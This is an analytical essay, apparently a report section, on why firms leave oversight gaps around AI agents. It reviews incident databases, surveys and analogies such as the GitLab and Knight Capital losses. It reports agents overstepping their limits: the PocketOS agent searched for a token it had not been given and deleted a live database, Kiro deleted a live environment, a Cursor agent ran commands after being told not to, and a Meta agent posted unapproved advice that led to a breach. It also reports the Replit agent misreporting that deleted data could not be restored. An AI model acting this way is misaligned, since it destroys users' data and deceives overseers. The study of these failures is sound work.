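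These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They will not cover most of the agents described so far, because fixing software or paying for ovens isn't normally a high-risk use under the Act, even though a coding agent with access to a live database can do a great deal of damage.

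The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, covers agents more directly. This voluntary framework advises organizations to limit an agent's access and autonomy before they deploy it, to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and to check from time to time that this oversight still works. For that check, a deployer could follow Anthropic's example and occasionally show its own reviewers a harmless request that looks dangerous.

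A deployer can apply such advice only to the systems it controls. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents that all belong to one organization from those that deal with other organizations' agents. The wholesaler can restrict its own payment agent and inspect its logs. If a supplier also uses an agent to send invoices and answer questions about them, the wholesaler needs the supplier's agreement to see what that agent did. If the wholesaler's agent deals with other agents on the open internet, there may be nobody to ask for their records.

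## How common are these failures?

Public databases hold several hundred incidents in which AI agents failed, so the deletions at Replit and PocketOS were not isolated cases. But nobody knows how often agents fail, because the databases leave out the agents that worked, and surveys mostly ask managers to rate their own firms. These surveys are often done for companies that sell a remedy.

### A collection of 695 incidents

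Wang and colleagues began with 3,754 records in two collections of publicly reported cases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They picked out records that named one of 98 agent products, carried an "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they read the reports behind 950 candidates and kept 695 in which a real agent had failed in its dealings with people.

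Wang and colleagues' collection probably holds about three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases. When they checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that about 230 of the 2,775 do. The databases are also incomplete. Of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both.

Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could count under several. They also divided the incidents by the agent's level of autonomy. At low autonomy, the user is involved in everything the agent contributes. At high autonomy, the agent makes decisions and acts on them, while people delegate, approve or watch. The table shows five of the 12 kinds, with each count as a share of the incidents at that level of autonomy.

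| Kind of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation: the agent reaches further or does more than the user asked | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Insufficient control: the user can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| Overextended authority: permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
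| Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it affects later steps or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| No timely intervention: people see the failure but have no chance to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

Boundary violations, the largest group with 261 incidents, make up the same share at both autonomy levels. The biggest difference is in how much time people had to step in, which is unsurprising because an agent that acts between check-ins leaves them less time. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of these groups, because journalists strongly influenced which cases became public. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so comparing the two columns partly means comparing older AI systems with newer ones.

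The collection covers much more than agents working in firms. One case classed as a boundary violation involved a photo tool that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, and the high-autonomy group includes a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. The figure of 261 is therefore not the number of times a firm's agent exceeded its permissions.

Wang and colleagues' main finding is that how someone deploys an agent helps determine what people can see, stop and undo. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Without the ability to pay, it could only have given him a list.

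The PocketOS deletion also fits this finding, but Wang and colleagues inferred the finding from reading reports. They recommend running one model under several settings, but did not do so themselves. They had to work out each agent's autonomy from news stories because neither database records it. The databases also don't record how many steps the agent took after a person last intervened, whether anyone had to approve the action, or whether the damage could be undone.

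### Why autonomy looks so dangerous in the Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalog of 487 events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. Only 184 records (38%) involve real harm, because the catalog also includes weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without hurting anyone.

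In 92 records, something went wrong without an attacker, as at Replit, and 87 of these failures caused real harm. According to the registry, 44 of the 92 involve systems that don't use generative AI, such as machines that control their own movements, and in ten others something other than the AI acted. In the remaining 38, a generative AI system acted, and 34 of those failures caused real harm.

Among the registry's generative systems that acted, 54% of the records for fully autonomous systems involve real harm, compared with 8% for approval-gated systems, which need a person's confirmation before a consequential action. The following table, which gives harmful records out of all records, shows why this difference doesn't establish that approval prompts prevent most harm.

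| How the event became public | Approval-gated | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 1 of 1 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure without an attacker | 1 of 1 | 13 of 16 |
| Weakness that somebody found and reported responsibly | 0 of 13 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Researchers who find a weakness usually report it before anyone gets hurt. Of the 25 records of approval-gated systems, 23 are such reports or demonstrations, so the share involving harm is low almost by definition. The other two describe events in real use, and both were harmful. Of the 59 records of fully autonomous systems, 33 come from real use. The difference in the share involving harm, 8% for approval-gated systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones, therefore mostly reflects how the events came to light.

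Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares in the full catalog as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of record types, and got 41% for approval-gated systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones. This adjustment isn't reliable either, because it gives great weight to the two or three approval-gated events from real use. Autonomy may well make harm more likely, but the registry can't show whether it does.

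A single source can also shift the figures. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of the 75 involved real harm. Leaving that site out raises the overall share of records involving real harm from 24% to 31%.

For studying oversight, the registry's most serious limit is missing information about safeguards. The sources for 390 of the 487 records don't describe how any safeguard performed. The registry also has no usable information on which tools an agent could reach or whether its actions were reversible, so it can't be used to count, for instance, how many of the harmful agents were running on a person's login. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

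### How often was supervision part of the problem?

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, tried to measure directly how common these failures are. They collected 62 incidents, 35 of them from the AI Incident Database, and asked which of four kinds of safeguard had failed: controls on the individual agent, management of how agents interact, human supervision, or day-to-day operations such as monitoring and the ability to reverse a change.

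They found that supervision was the main failure in only 2 of the 62 incidents (3%), but at least a contributing failure in 43 (69%).

The coding rules explain much of the difference. When several safeguards failed, Telukunta and colleagues classified the incident mainly by the earliest safeguard that could have stopped it, and they put controls on the individual agent first in that order. Suppose a tired reviewer approves a command that deletes a database. A narrower permission would also have stopped the deletion, so the incident counts mainly as a control failure, with supervision as a contributing failure. Almost any failure of supervision could end up in the control category this way, so the 3% is far too low as a measure of how often supervision failed.

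The 69% figure has a different weakness, which is that another careful coder might have arrived at a very different number. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, did the initial coding, and the first author settled disagreements. The models agreed fairly well on the main code, but their lists of contributing failures had an average overlap of just 0.173, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists). The 69% figure depends mostly on those lists.

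The definition of a supervision failure also leaves out some clear oversight gaps. It requires that a person was in a position to oversee the agent but lacked the capacity, the authority or an adequate understanding of the agent. If a firm wrongly believed that somebody was reviewing the agent's work, the incident would not meet this definition. The definition also groups reviewers who misunderstood the agent with those who had no time.

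Telukunta and colleagues predicted that supervision and interactions between agents would be the main failure in a substantial share of incidents. The share was 15%, and they acknowledge that the prediction failed. They then treat the contributing failures as the better evidence. They may be right that the coding rule hid the pattern they expected, but the coders agreed least about the contributing failures.

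In a separate exercise, they scored 35 companies' agents from public material such as case studies and engineering blogs. All 35 fell into the lowest of five bands. None had published evidence of managing how agents interact, and the scoring gives most weight to a company's weakest area. A company that supervises its agents well but never writes about it would score zero for supervision, so the scores are a better measure of what companies publish than of what they do.

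### Why a count is not a failure rate

To calculate a failure rate from a collection of incidents, we would need to know how many agents were in use and what share of their failures became public. Suppose *N* agents are in use, a fraction *p* of them fail in a year, and a fraction *r* of those failures become public. The collection then gains *N* × *p* × *r* incidents that year, and this total is all it gives us for working out *p*.

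Agents with fewer reported incidents can still fail more often, because incident counts also depend on how many agents are in use and what share of their failures become public. Suppose that in one year a database gains 60 incidents involving coding agents and 6 involving agents that pay invoices. Suppose also that firms were running 400,000 coding agents and 5,000 invoice agents, and that 5% of the coding failures became public but only 2% of the invoice failures, because a firm that overpays a supplier can quietly ask for the money back. The coding agents then had 1,200 failures, or 3 per 1,000 agents, while the invoice agents had 300, or 60 per 1,000 agents, which is twenty times the rate.

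If there were 500,000 invoice agents instead of 5,000, the same 6 reports would imply a failure rate of 0.06%, much lower than for coding agents. We couldn't tell from the database which number of agents was correct.

Trends are just as hard to establish. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites Stanford University's count of 362 AI incidents of all kinds in 2025, up from 233 the year before. That is a rise of 55%, but if the use of AI doubled in the same period and reporting stayed the same, the failure rate fell. Telukunta and colleagues' record contains 37 incidents from 2025 and only 11 from the first seven months of 2026, a pace of about 19 a year, although they describe it as accelerating. The lower pace probably does not mean that agents became twice as safe, since counts for the latest months nearly always look low until more incidents are reported and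 added to databases.

Reporting is also uneven. Wang and colleagues warn that public records may favor severe cases, consumer products and stories in English, and that failures a firm catches internally rarely appear. The worst omission for the study of oversight is failures nobody has noticed, such as an agent overpaying a firm's suppliers for a year, which are missing from all of these collections. Even the 152 incidents under "undetected failure" were eventually detected.

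Aviation has the same difficulty. NASA runs a voluntary system for reporting safety problems, and it warns that the reports can't be used to estimate how often the problems happen. The reports are still useful for finding out what can go wrong, which is also the best use for collections of AI incidents.

### Who counted what in the surveys

For a report published in January 2026, Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organizations' AI programs. Only 21% said their organization had a mature governance model for AI agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear limits on which decisions an agent may make alone, real-time monitoring, and a record of everything the agent did.

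With so many respondents, the 21% is unlikely to be a sampling fluke, but it is a self-assessment that nobody checked. The other 79% may include firms with good monitoring and poor records, as well as firms with nothing. Deloitte also sells advice on governing AI, so it benefits if executives worry that their AI governance is immature. Its Australian footnotes showed that people may not follow governance rules that are sound on paper.

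Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi give bleaker figures: only 38% of organizations monitor their AI traffic from end to end, including prompts, tool calls and outputs, and only 17% monitor exchanges between agents. They credit both figures to a survey by EY, the accounting and consulting firm, and the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group that promotes a security standard for AI agents.

This attribution appears to be wrong. The source they list is Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, a March 2026 article about a briefing by the consortium. It contains neither figure and mentions EY only for a separate survey about financial losses.

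Both figures match a survey by Akto, a company that sells software for monitoring agents and blocking their unsafe actions. They appear in an article by Akto's chief of staff, Vineet, in *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025*. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) also reported the 38% figure in December, three months before the consortium's briefing was in the news.

The figures are much less impressive when attributed to the correct source, Akto's survey of just over 100 security and AI leaders. Even with a random sample of that size, the 17% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) also reports that 94% of security leaders plan to evaluate products built to secure agents, which is what Akto sells. People who answer a security vendor's survey may be unusually worried about security, though that doesn't make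 their answers false.

The real EY survey is larger and measures financial losses from AI in general, not just from agents. EY (2025) questioned 975 senior executives in August and September 2025. Of these, 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks, and 64% reported losses of more than $1 million. According to Insurance Journal (2025), every respondent worked at an organization with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, so a $1 million loss is less than 0.1% of revenue. EY sells consulting too. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is behind the AIUC-1 standard, works in AI certification and insurance, as its staff explained on the podcast Security & GRC Decoded.

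Mix-ups like this are easy to make because the surveys produce such similar numbers. Three sources report a figure of 21%, each for a different measure. In Deloitte's survey, 21% of organizations have mature governance of agents. In Akto's, 21% have a complete, up-to-date list of their agents and connections. In the consortium's briefing, according to Help Net Security, 21% of executives have complete visibility into what their agents can do and which data they use. Someone who sees all three figures may think they confirm the same result.

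### Have most firms had an incident?

Surveys that ask about failures directly give widely different results. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, published *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey commissioned by Zenity, which sells security for agents. According to BriefGlance's *AI Agent Security Lags, 53% of Firms Report Scope Violations*, the survey found that 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended scope, and 47% had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Economist Enterprise (2026) surveyed more than 800 people, with support from the data-security company Rubrik, and found that 98% of organizations had experienced a disruptive incident related to an agent.

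Part of the difference must come from the questions. An agent that got stuck and held up a report could count as a "disruptive incident", but fewer people would call it a security incident. The Economist Enterprise figure also has no one-year limit.

The amount of work that firms give their agents also matters. If an agent fails once in every 10,000 tasks, 47% of firms that give it about 6,300 tasks a year will have at least one failure, compared with 98% of firms that give it 39,000, even though the agent is equally reliable in both groups. The share of firms with an incident is therefore a poor measure of how often agents go wrong, and it will approach 100% as firms use agents more, even if the agents improve.

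Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory on trustworthy AI and cofounded a company that sells AI security, told Help Net Security that the field is "too nascent" for controlled comparisons of incident rates between firms with different safeguards.

### What the numbers support

The collections show that at least 28 public incidents involve a highly autonomous agent whose authority had spread beyond its original purpose, and at least 34 involve a generative system that caused real harm without an attacker. We can't add the three collections together because they all draw partly on the same databases, and at least two include the Replit deletion. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from another company that sells agent security, reports 188 cases without an attacker.

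Many large firms, perhaps most, probably also lack complete monitoring of their agents. The survey results agree on this even though the questions differed, but nearly everyone who paid for the surveys would benefit from that finding.

None of this gives a failure rate per agent or per task, or shows whether agents fail more often than the employees they replace. The companies that run agents are best placed to find out, because their logs also include sessions in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's study of harmful Claude Code sessions made some progress toward this, but it covered only flagged sessions.

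These sources also don't record what a firm believed about its agent before something went wrong. The incident collections describe what the agent did, and the surveys cover which controls a firm has. A manager who answers that nobody monitors the agents is not mistaken about the firm's oversight, so that answer indicates an accepted risk rather than an oversight gap. The firms most likely to have a gap are among the 21% that told Deloitte their governance was mature, and nobody tested whether they were right.

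The closest thing to such a test is a survey reported by the technology news site DIGIT. It found that 68% of organizations had high confidence in their view of their agents, but 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year, so at least half were in both groups. Some may have become confident because they had just found the missing agents. The survey also concerns how many agents a firm has, and a firm could understand what an agent is and still miscount its own.

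## Are mistaken beliefs the cause, or something else?

A firm can leave a gap in its oversight of an AI agent without misunderstanding what the agent is. Its engineers may have done poor work, or its managers may have known about the risk and accepted it to save time. The AI model may have failed to follow a reasonable instruction, or the firm may have believed a vendor's promises. Poor engineering seems to be the strongest of these alternative explanations, because companies lost databases and large sums of money in similar ways before they had agents.

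### Two disasters without an agent

In January 2017 GitLab, whose website stores code for software teams, had two copies of its database. Customers used the *primary*, and the *secondary* stood by in case the primary failed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how a heavy load one evening made the secondary fall so far behind that engineers had to empty it and copy all the data from the primary again. Part of the load came from a job deleting the account of a GitLab employee whom a troll had reported for abuse.

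The copying program hung with no explanation. An engineer suspected leftover files and wiped the database directory again, but this time on the primary by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes of data.

GitLab then looked for its daily backups and found none. The backup program used an old version of a tool that didn't work with the newer database. It sent an email each time it failed, but the mail server rejected them because they lacked a required signature. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers either, because "we assumed that our other backup procedures were sufficient enough". Nobody had the job of testing the backups. Luckily, an engineer had copied the database to a test system about six hours earlier for an unrelated experiment. GitLab restored that copy but lost roughly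 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unwanted trading on August 1, 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, describes the incident in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

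Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and used a counter to stop once it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out orders but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server with the switch set, Power Peg started and kept trading.

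Knight's staff had several chances to stop Power Peg. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and people generally didn't read them. Senior staff later saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so Power Peg started on those too.

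The table compares these losses with two of the agent incidents.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | GitLab, 2017 | Kiro at AWS, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Install new trading code | Rebuild a standby database | Fix a problem in a live service | Routine work in a test copy |
| Harmful step | Forgotten code traded without stopping | An engineer wiped the wrong database | The agent deleted the live environment | The agent deleted the live database |
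| Missing safeguard | A second technician's review and an automatic limit | Working backups | A second engineer's approval | A narrower token and a delay on deletion |
| False belief about the firm's own systems | The controls satisfied the SEC's rule | The backups were adequate | The engineer's role had narrower permissions | The token could only manage web domains |

The cases in the last row don't fit well with the explanation that mistaken ideas of AI cause the gaps. All four firms were wrong about their own systems, which a firm can be whatever it believes about AI agents. PocketOS also expected too much of its agent, but its founder, Crane, says the company would not have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

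### What the agents added

The GitLab engineer had a good reason to delete a database directory, because the procedure required an empty one. The engineer's only mistake was deleting it on the wrong machine. But Kiro and the PocketOS agent each took a drastic step that the task didn't call for, and the PocketOS agent also searched for the access it needed to do so.

An agent can also make recovery harder. The GitLab engineer almost immediately realized what had happened, and the team asked colleagues for help. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore his data.

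Most of the other failures were familiar. Bad engineering probably explains much of the size of these losses, so Amazon has a point when it claims any tool could have caused its outage.

GitLab decided to focus mainly on making recovery easier and showing engineers more clearly which machine they were using. It did not want to rely on blocking dangerous commands, because blocking one way of deleting data leaves the others open. Nine years later, PocketOS's written rule against destructive git commands had the same weakness.

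We can separate bad engineering from a mistaken idea of AI by asking whether an arrangement would have been reasonably safe if only careful people used it. Railway's instant deletions would not have been, because a customer had lost a database that way with no mention of an agent. Storing a token in an unrelated file was careless, but it was a fairly small danger until PocketOS used an agent that would search for it. The token is therefore a better candidate for a gap that came from misunderstanding agents.

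### Did firms know the risk and accept it?

Amazon had strong commercial reasons to get its engineers using Kiro, so it set an 80% target for weekly use. In November 2025, a few weeks before the outage, Amazon told them in a memo that it did not plan to support additional AI development tools from other companies, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025).

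The pressure continued after the outages. Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, describes Amazon employees who reportedly ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard that counted *tokens*, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Amazon had told staff that the count would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers watched it anyway, and one spoke of "so much pressure".

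An employee at Meta built a similar leaderboard covering about 85,000 workers, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is an average of about 700 million tokens each, far more than anyone could review. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said of heavy spending on tokens, "Keep doing it. No limit."

In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) accuses Amazon of cutting staff, pushing the remaining teams to use AI, and then blaming people for supervising it badly. He points out that peer review, Amazon's remedy for the Kiro outage, needs the kind of people Amazon has been laying off. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, admits he hasn't used Kiro at scale and doesn't think Amazon's outages were unusually frequent or severe.

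A target for using AI is not necessarily reckless. Gil Luria, an analyst who told Roytburg that the leaderboards didn't sound healthy, also thinks most people won't change how they work without an incentive. The history of electric motors offers some support for that view.

There is much less evidence that firms knew about the particular risks beforehand. More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter in November 2025 about the company's "aggressive rollout" of AI (Fortune, 2025), but their complaints were about the climate, jobs and surveillance, not about agents deleting live systems. The cybersecurity consultant Lukasz Olejnik warned against "speed for its own sake" in an interview with Rogelberg, but only in March 2026, after the outages.

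A firm can also receive a warning and fail to see what it implies. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data by mistake. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems might send erroneous orders. Overlooking that risk is different from weighing it and accepting it.

Even a deliberate gamble depends on how likely someone thinks a loss is. Suppose that replacing PocketOS's token with a narrower one would have taken ten minutes, and that losing the database meant 40 hours of extra work for the company. Counting only this time, the replacement is worthwhile if the chance of such a loss is above 10/2,400, or about 0.4%. A hurried founder who assumes that agents never search for passwords would estimate the chance as nearly zero. One who had seen an agent do it would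 probably replace the token. Deadlines matter in both cases, but the mistaken belief makes skipping the replacement seem safe.

Some firms seem to have given up controls they understood. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi report that the share of organizations requiring IT approval before deploying an AI tool fell from 45% to 38%. If the figures are right and the surveys covered similar firms, this looks more like a choice than ignorance, since firms would know about a rule they were dropping. Commercial pressure is probably a better explanation than mistaken beliefs.

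### Would more reliable models close the gap?

Lemkin told Replit's agent not to change anything, and Yue told OpenClaw to wait. Both instructions were reasonable, and a person would have had little trouble following them. Perhaps the deployers understood their agents well enough, but the agents were faulty.

Crane describes another example from December 2025. A Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that should have limited the agent to reading files until the user approved its plan. So the failure was at least partly in the software around the model, and a better model alone might not have fixed it.

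Better models would still help a great deal. If an agent faces 2,000 situations a year that could lead it to break a prohibition, raising its compliance rate from 99.9% to 99.999% would cut the risk of at least one violation from 86% to about 2%. But if the firm then gave its agents a hundred times as much work, the risk would return to 86%.

Reliability may also make supervisors less attentive. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes decades of automation research, including the finding that people pay less attention to the parts of a job that a machine handles. Experienced programmers develop shortcuts with coding agents, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts become more tempting the more often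 they work.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 resumes. He gave recommendations from an AI system to a random selection of the recruiters and randomly varied the quality of the recommendations. The Innovation Growth Lab reports that recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. Those with the worse AI spent more time on the resumes and, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, were less likely to automatically select the recommended candidate.

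The recruiters were judging recommendations, not supervising an agent that could act by itself, so the size of the effect may be quite different for agents. Still, a better model could produce worse results if its supervisor becomes less careful. Suppose a model makes a harmful mistake in 5% of tasks and its supervisor catches 80% of the mistakes. Then 1% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. If a better model makes harmful mistakes in only 2% of tasks, but its supervisor catches 40% of them, the share rises to 1.2%.

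However, large improvements in reliability should outweigh a loss of attention, because a model that makes mistakes in 0.5% of tasks does better than either combination even if nobody checks it. That may not hold if firms respond by giving agents work in which a single mistake does far more harm.

Unreliable models explain why an agent did something harmful, but not why nobody stopped it. Oversight exists because people and machines sometimes fail. A deployer that assumes an agent can't act against an instruction is mistaken about what an agent is. It would still be mistaken if the agent were more obedient, although the mistake would be less dangerous.

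### What the vendors promised

Deployers may get their mistaken ideas from vendors. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that might destroy a live system. He also complains that Railway advertised its volume backups as protection for data, while its documentation said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Someone who read only the advertising would have expected the backups to survive. Crane was not neutral, though, and may have emphasized the vendors' promises over PocketOS's own choices.

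Vendors often reassure customers and pass responsibility back to them in the same document. In a security notice, AWS (2025) asked customers to upgrade from affected versions of Kiro and Amazon Q Developer. It mentioned the products' "Human-in-the-Loop protections" but recommended that customers evaluate and set up their own security controls. A busy manager might remember only that a human was in the loop and miss that the protections were not enough.

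A software vendor and its customer can also each assume that the other is responsible. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants and allegedly rejected people because of their age, race or disability. Workday argued that it only provided software, while the employers assumed that Workday was handling compliance. If this account is right, the employers were mistaken about a contract, but not necessarily about AI.

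A vendor's claim is often the source of a mistaken belief, so both explanations can be right, but the remedies differ. If firms misunderstand agents because they compare them to older software or to employees, training might help. If firms are repeating what a salesperson told them, it would be more useful to make vendors describe their products accurately.

The vendors may be mistaken too. Railway's chief executive was also surprised by the deletion at PocketOS, so he was probably not hiding the danger from customers.

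### When the companies that build AI get it wrong

Meta develops AI models and agents, so its engineers should understand them better than a car rental firm's supplier does. In March 2026, a Meta engineer used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*.

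Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* reports that the colleague followed the advice, which gave some engineers access to systems and sensitive data they should not have been able to see. The breach lasted two hours. Meta said that "no user data was mishandled", and a source said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

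Meta's spokesperson blamed the engineer who acted on the agent's advice. In comments to The Verge, quoted by Slashdot, the spokesperson said that the agent had only answered a question and that the engineer should have known better or made other checks. A disclaimer showed that a bot had written the answer, and the engineer's reply showed that they knew this. Meta's internal report mentioned other problems that contributed to the breach, but the press accounts don't specify them. Ordinary bad engineering may therefore have caused much of the damage, as it may have in the Amazon outage that followed bad advice from an outdated wiki.

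The engineer knew that the answer came from a bot, which counts against the idea that people at Meta mistook the agent for a person. But the disclaimer showed only that a bot had written the answer, not whether anyone had checked it, so the engineer may still have assumed that the colleague who ran the agent had read the answer before it was posted. Answers on an employee forum normally come from someone who would be embarrassed to be wrong.

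Like Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are expert companies that have had such trouble. Both have disclosed that AI agents left test environments and entered other organizations' systems, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

If the companies that build AI have these failures, understanding AI is not enough to prevent them, and this is the hardest fact for the belief explanation to account for. One reply is that building a model and knowing how an organization will use it take different expertise. A researcher may know exactly how a model learned to follow instructions but not which permissions an engineer's account has collected over the years, or who acts on answers in a forum. In a company of 85,000 people, the engineer who followed the agent's advice may never have worked on a model.

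GitLab's missing backups are an example of the difference. GitLab's software chose the version of the backup tool by checking which database was on the same machine, and it chose the old version if it found none. Somebody at GitLab must have known this, because GitLab had written the software. But GitLab ran its backups from a machine with no database, and nobody connected the two facts until it needed the backups.

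This reply is convincing, but it changes the explanation. The original claim was that firms leave gaps because they don't understand what an agent is. If what they don't know about is accounts, forums and backup machines, then they are mistaken about their own organization, and the histories of motors and early computers are less relevant. GitLab and Knight made that kind of mistake when there was no new technology to misunderstand.

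The expert companies probably use agents more than most firms and deliberately test what their models can do, so we can't tell from public incidents whether they fail more or less often than other firms relative to how much work their agents do. Misunderstanding AI may still make a gap in oversight more likely, just as smoking makes lung cancer more likely even though some people who never smoked get it.

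### Evidence that could separate the causes

A single incident can't settle whether mistaken beliefs are the cause, because several causes may all have been necessary. PocketOS would have kept its database if the agent had obeyed the spirit of its rules, if the token had granted narrower permissions, or if Railway had delayed the deletion.

Records from before an incident would help more. Knight's case is unusual because investigators could establish what its staff had believed. In 2011 the staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the SEC's rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Eight senior employees later signed statements for the chief executive, and all eight believed that Knight was complying with the rule.

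A similar record for an agent might be an access request with an explanation of why the agent can safely have the access. An explanation such as "It runs under the engineer's role because it only does what the engineer asks" would be good evidence of a mistaken idea of AI, while "We will limit this account after the launch" would point to commercial pressure.

Written records can mislead, though. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. He thought he was certifying that its controls complied. Someone can also edit a record, as reportedly happened to Amazon's briefing note about its outages. Investigators would need to see the drafts and interview the people who wrote them.

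Surveys of confidence are weak evidence that organizations hold mistaken beliefs. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite one in which organizations reported 82% confidence in governing their agents, although they actively monitored only 47.1% of them. Elsewhere, the same paper gives 47.1% as the share of agents that organizations don't monitor. Even if the first version is correct, a firm might reasonably be confident because it monitors its more dangerous agents.

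Comparing similar firms would be better, because each explanation leads us to expect a different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern that would support it |
|---|---|
| Mistaken ideas of AI | Firms with similar staff, vendors and deadlines leave different gaps depending on what they think an agent is |
| Bad engineering | Firms with gaps around agents have the same gaps around ordinary scripts and employees |
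| Commercial pressure | Gaps increase with deadlines and usage targets, and staff can name the missing checks when asked |
| Unreliable models | Harmful actions fall sharply after a model upgrade, with the same permissions and workload |
| Vendors' claims | Customers of one vendor share the same false belief, and it disappears when the vendor corrects its documents |

Firms choose their vendors and deadlines, so even researchers who compare firms carefully could confuse the effects of those choices with the effects of mistaken beliefs. An experiment would avoid much of this problem. A large company could give all its teams the same agent and deadline, but describe the agent as software to a randomly chosen half and as a new colleague to the other half. Before the agent started work, the researchers would record which permissions and checks each team chose.

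The experiment would have to be fairly large. If 30% of teams gave the agent too much access under one description and 20% under the other, the company would need about 290 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Amazon or Meta could probably find that many teams, but most firms could not. A short description might also do little to change ideas people formed over years of working with software and colleagues, so finding no difference would not prove that those ideas are harmless.
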